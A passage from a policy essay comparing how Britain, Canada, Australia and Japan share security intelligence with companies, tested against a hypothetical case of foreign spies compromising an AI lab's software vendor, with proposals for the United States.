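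If 160 people each work one day a week, they do the work of 32 full-time staff, or about eight if they work one day a month. NCSC teams rated more than 80% of their secondees as at least "valuable", but those ratings measure what the agency gained, and the teams were judging people they had agreed to take. There seems to be no similar figure for what the secondees' employers learned.

A secondee would probably help an AI lab most before anyone had written a warning. If the two foreign officers in the invented case had named only the software vendor, a secondee who had run a training cluster might have known at once that labs used its monitoring tool. But when she returned to her own job the next day, she would be unable to mention the dangerous vendor. Britain's Official Secrets Act, which makes some damaging disclosures a crime, presumably covers secondees.

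MI5 mostly warns whole industries at once. *'Expect to be spied on'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency's director general, Ken McCallum, told British technology start-ups to expect foreign spies to target them. The speech might lead a founder who had never considered the risk to check investors and new staff more carefully, but a frontier lab already expects spies and would learn little from it.

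The NPSA and NCSC turn this general warning into practical help through a campaign called Secure Innovation. According to techUK's *Launch of the Secure Innovation Security Review Scheme* (2025), the government offered to pay part of the cost of security reviews for up to 500 early-stage technology companies. If an approved reviewer noticed that a start-up installed every supplier's updates automatically, the reviewer could fix the weakness in the vendor case without seeing any intelligence.

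British officials have warned universities more personally. In April 2024 McCallum, the deputy prime minister and the head of the NCSC briefed the vice-chancellors of 24 leading universities. They warned that foreign states could use British research to strengthen their armed forces and economies, according to the BBC's *Foreign states targeting UK universities, MI5 warns*, though the public accounts named no country. The Record reported that ministers were also considering having MI5 vet key researchers in a small share of sensitive projects, which might allow senior university officials to receive intelligence briefings. A second round of briefings in February 2026 came with a £3 million package, according to The Independent's *Universities and politicians briefed on China and Russia spy threat*. The package includes a secure portal where university leaders can report suspicious approaches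 directly to the security services. The portal carries information from universities to the government, and sharing in that direction is also easier for AI labs.

Britain's public dealings with AI companies are mostly about what their models can do. In the UK Government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister said the government held "sovereign classified intelligence" that industry could not replicate, but his examples of cooperation with AI companies were about testing, such as the AI Security Institute's work on Anthropic's Mythos model. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that in July 2026 the NCSC asked frontier labs to help build Cyber Shield, a national defence system that will use AI agents. The labs' role would be to help provide protection, but working regularly with their engineers would also make it easier for the NCSC to warn them.

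In October, McCallum announced the launch of a more relevant body, the AI Threat Assessment Centre (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*). Its analysts could be the specialist readers that AI companies lack in Washington, but it isn't yet clear whether they will study threats to the labs as well as threats from AI, or whether any lab will see their work.

### Canada changed its law

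Until June 2024, Canada's intelligence service, CSIS, had no legal power to share specific intelligence with a company just to help it protect itself. It could give general, unclassified briefings, and could share more only if it expected to get new information in return or to reduce a threat in a concrete way. Trevor Neiman of the Business Council of Canada told The Logic that the outdated law left businesses "fending for themselves".

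Section 19(2.1) of the Government of Canada's *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (2024) now lets CSIS disclose information to "any person or entity" to build resilience against threats to Canada's security. CSIS must first have given the information to a federal department whose work it concerns. The disclosure can't include personal information about any Canadian citizen, permanent resident or person in Canada other than the recipient, or name any Canadian company other than the recipient.

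Warnings can include classified information. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to CSIS Act Disclosure Authorities* gives the example of a territorial cabinet member whom a foreign state wants to exploit. Before the amendments, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) could offer the politician only a general briefing. It can now share classified information about how and why the state is targeting them. CSIS still has to decide whether the disclosure would expose a source, but protecting the recipient can now be a sufficient reason to share the information.

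Suppose CSIS, rather than the NSA, had overheard the two officers, and the lab had an office in Toronto.

| What CSIS might want to tell the lab | Under section 19(2.1) |
|---|---|
| An American vendor's update server is unsafe | Allowed |
| A Canadian vendor's update server is unsafe | CSIS can't name the vendor to the lab |
| A named employee in Toronto works for a foreign service | Not allowed |
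| The foreign service wants the weights of a certain model | Allowed |

The ban on naming other Canadian companies makes it harder to warn customers about supply-chain attacks, because the supplier's name is the most useful part of the warning. CSIS could tell the Canadian supplier about the problem with its server and hope that the supplier fixed it or warned its customers. That would be risky if someone at the supplier were helping the foreign service.

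CSIS has two ways around these limits. The Minister of Public Safety can approve a disclosure that includes the names if it is essential in the public interest and that interest clearly outweighs the invasion of privacy. CSIS must then report the disclosure to an independent review agency. CSIS can also disclose information as a "threat reduction measure" if it has reasonable grounds to believe an activity is a threat and expects the disclosure to reduce it. One kind of measure, which CSIS's *Operations and analysis* calls "leveraging", means giving a third party information so they can act on it. This closely fits the vendor case. But CSIS took only 16 threat reduction measures of all kinds in 2025, and some disclosures might need a court warrant, so a lab shouldn't expect such disclosures to be routine.

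CSIS used the new power 28 times in 2024, about once a week after it took effect. CSIS's *Modernizing policy, partnerships and transparency* mentions briefings for provincial and territorial governments, Indigenous organizations, religious and community groups, and the Business Council. So only some of the 28 went to business, and the named recipients include no AI company. In an October 2025 email to journalists (*Narwhal/IJF interview request*), a CSIS spokesperson wrote that the minister's route had never been used to reach anyone outside government, and that a proposed Canada Security Alliance Council was still "conceptual". CSIS doesn't appear to have published a count of resilience disclosures for 2025.

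In September 2025, CSIS issued a public alert that was more specific than most. It warned technology start-ups about pitch competitions linked to the Chinese government, where founders present their ideas to win money. The text, reproduced by CSIS (2026), names a Chinese association that has collected more than 7,400 project pitches since 2016, and describes contests that ask for patent details, business strategies and passport data. CSIS could name the association because much of its evidence came from the association's own public statements. An AI start-up could act on the alert immediately by declining an invitation, without putting a source at risk.

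### Australia sends indicators by machine

ASD's main channel for companies is the Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing (CTIS) platform. It sends domains, malware signatures and descriptions of attackers' methods directly to partners' security software, and partners can send information back. To use it, a company must join ASD's partnership programme as a Cyber Security Network Partner, according to ASD (2024). Membership is voluntary for companies, as Splunk's *Uniting for Collective Defence* notes, but federal agencies have had to use the platform since July 2025.

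Microsoft reports that the platform carries an average of 129,000 unique indicators a month, or more than 4,000 a day. No engineer could read that many, so ASD worked with Microsoft and later Splunk on software that connects the platform to security tools companies already use. Both companies sell those tools, so their praise for CTIS is weak evidence that it works. InnovationAus' *ASD plugs Microsoft intel into cyber threat platform* says that ASD built CTIS after industry asked for better sharing, but that it had "struggled to gain traction". The requirement for federal agencies that Pollock (2025) reports in *Splunk partners with Australian Signals Directorate* should increase its use, but doesn't show that companies find the information valuable.

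The best public example of such a warning involves a criminal group rather than a state. According to Microsoft, several partners of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) noticed activity by the Black Basta ransomware group, and ASD then sent all its partners details of the group's operations and advice on stopping it. ASD didn't need to reveal anything secret because the warning began with what companies saw on their own networks.

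That arrangement could also help to hide that an indicator came from secret intelligence. If ASD added the domain from the intercept to a day's 4,000 indicators, a foreign service that found it might assume a company had reported it. This would work only if the platform hid who had supplied each item, and the foreign service could still watch for the domain through a front company that joined the programme. The lab would receive the domain with no explanation of why it mattered, so it would not learn that an attack was due within ten days or that it should stop installing the vendor's updates.

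No frontier lab appears to have announced that it is a CTIS partner. Microsoft comes closest, since it develops AI models as well as security software, but its publicity about CTIS is about the security software.

### Japan clears companies by contract

Before 2025, Japan's security clearances covered only its more sensitive government secrets. A 2024 law created a second clearance system for less sensitive information about economic security, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2024). It took effect on 16 May 2025 (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is Japan's Security Clearance System?*). A report as sensitive as the intercept would probably come under the older law, so a ministry that wanted to use the new system would first have to produce a less detailed version.

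Article 10 of Japan's *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (Japanese Law Translation, 2024) lets a ministry share such information with an approved company under a contract. A company can qualify by helping to remove weaknesses in important systems or by researching innovative technologies, so it apparently doesn't have to be selling the ministry anything. The contract must specify which employees will see the information, who will be responsible for it, what facilities the company needs and how it will train its staff. If another agency designated the information as secret, that agency must consent, which resembles the American rule on originators.

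The law covers services and supply chains that daily life and the economy depend on, and the critical products it covers include computer programs. A widely used AI model could therefore qualify, but no Japanese ministry appears to have confirmed that one does.

Employees must agree to vetting, which covers criminal records, drug and alcohol use, mental health, finances, past mishandling of information, any links to espionage or terrorism, and the nationalities of close relatives. A successful result normally lasts ten years, and another agency can reuse it without a new investigation. The articles on who may handle the information don't require Japanese citizenship. The Canadian engineer who can't get an American clearance might therefore be eligible in a Tokyo office, although the government could still judge his foreign ties too great a risk. Anyone who discloses the information without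 permission faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to 5 million yen, or both, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Summary of the Act on the Protection and Utilization of Critical Economic*.

On the day the clearance system took effect, Japan enacted a separate law on active cyber defence. It will come fully into force by 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan's Active Cyber Defense Law*. The law creates a council through which the government can share confidential information with infrastructure operators and IT vendors. They join only if they consent, and the council may then ask them for data (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The law also deals with unauthorized disclosure by members, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*.

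An AI company might join the council as an IT vendor. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law* says that membership will involve clearances for company representatives. It also expects the government to limit what international companies can see, so a foreign AI company might get less than a Japanese one. *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* describes a plan to pass on information from foreign governments about threats and undisclosed software flaws. If the plan works and Washington agrees, American intelligence about a supplier could reach a company in Tokyo through the council.

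The council's mixed membership could be a problem in the vendor case. If the vendor were a member, a warning to all members would also reach the company whose server the foreign service controlled. An honest vendor could shut the server down within an hour, but if the foreign service was reading the vendor's email, it would learn about the warning just as quickly. The government would do better to brief the lab separately, which would make the council less useful for this kind of threat.

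### When a lab has offices in several countries

Suppose the lab's engineers in San Francisco, London and Tokyo run the training cluster in eight-hour shifts. The FBI shows the head of security in San Francisco a report marked NOFORN. She can't tell her British and Japanese colleagues, so people who know nothing about the threat run the cluster for 16 hours a day. A British employee of the lab isn't entitled to read the report even if the US government has already released it to the British government.

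A warning that starts abroad can also fail to reach the people who need to act on it. If MI5 privately warns the manager of the London office, she may need MI5's permission before she calls San Francisco, where the decision to stop the updates has to be made. If a Japanese ministry gives the Tokyo office secret information under the new law, Article 10 bars that office from passing it on, with a few exceptions for bodies such as courts and parliament but none for a parent company.

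Under Article 8, the ministry can also share the information with a foreign government that protects it equally well. An American agency could then pass the warning to the lab in San Francisco, but it would need Japanese consent first and might also have to write its own tearline. Throughout this process, an employee in the Tokyo office would know about the threat but be unable to warn colleagues in San Francisco.

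Canadian law is less restrictive on this point. "Any person or entity" includes an American company, so CSIS could in principle brief the San Francisco office directly if the plot also threatened Canada's security, but it would probably tell the FBI first to avoid interfering with an American investigation.

A lab can prevent some of these problems by telling each government in advance who controls its clusters. MI5 could then ask for the right person, or approve a call to San Francisco as part of the briefing. Unclassified warnings avoid the problem altogether. CSIS says that companies in all the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) can use the Secure Innovation guidance. *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026) reports that the alliance also issued a warning about AI threats in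 June 2026 that urged companies to adopt AI. An engineer in any of the lab's offices could read that warning, but a public warning of that kind would not name a vendor.

Trust between close allies has limits too. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Citing Politico, Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, although it had let the institute test Mythos earlier in the year.

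Although the request was about models, it could also affect British warnings to the labs. Nobody has reported that Washington told the labs to refuse them. But if GCHQ learned that a foreign intelligence service wanted one of the new models, its analysts might need to ask the lab what the model could do and where its weights were stored. A lab that had just agreed to keep the model from British testers might want to check with Washington before answering. Regular testing also gives officials and engineers a reason to talk, and British officials who no longer meet the lab's staff are less likely to know whom to call.

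American officials may have had a reasonable case for getting access first. If a new model can find serious flaws in software, a few weeks' delay in sharing it gives the US government time to fix its own systems, and every additional copy or account increases the chance of a leak. But Britain's systems also need protection, and the institute's staff were probably among the foreign officials best able to understand the risk. The delay would be easier to defend if it had a fixed end date.

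### What could the United States copy?

Canada's resilience rule is the most useful part of these systems for American labs. A president could similarly change the US executive order so that protecting a likely target of a foreign state counts as a need to know. The change would settle whether a lab's engineer can qualify, though it wouldn't force the NSA to share anything.

Copying Canada's full ban on naming other domestic companies would be a mistake. The ban addresses a fair concern by protecting businesses from rumours based on weak intelligence, and American agencies already have privacy rules for the same purpose. A better rule would let an agency name a supplier when the supplier's customers need the name to protect themselves, and require the agency to tell the supplier as soon as it safely can.

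British secondments would also work well in the United States, perhaps at the NSA's AI Security Center. A dozen secondees could cover every leading American AI lab. The objection that Britain is small enough for officials to know the important people in each industry therefore has very little force for frontier AI, though it has some for banks and energy companies, of which the United States has thousands. The American citizenship rule would exclude many good candidates, and secondees would have the same conflicts of interest as the proposed reserve corps of experts. Secondees should mainly explain to analysts how labs work, because they could do that even on days when they saw no secret reports.

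Some of Britain's advantages come from how it organizes its agencies. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so the people who advise companies and those who intercept messages have the same director. In the United States, the FBI or CISA has to ask the NSA. An American president couldn't easily copy the British arrangement without merging agencies, but could get part of the benefit by letting the AI Security Center, which is already part of the NSA, contact AI labs directly.

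Australia's platform would add less, because US agencies already exchange indicators with companies in bulk. Its integration with ordinary security software is still worth copying, since a lab is more likely to use indicators that arrive in a tool its engineers already use.

Japan's council may be too new to judge, and its clearance law solves some problems that the United States doesn't have, such as the lack of a system for less sensitive secrets. But two details look useful. Japan vets a person once, and every agency can rely on the result for ten years, which would save labs time if American agencies accepted each other's decisions as readily. Vetting under the Japanese law also considers each person's foreign ties, without making citizenship an absolute condition. The US government is unlikely to let noncitizens read a report like the intercept, but it might let them read a Secret tearline,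 which the Canadian engineer could then see before his next shift.
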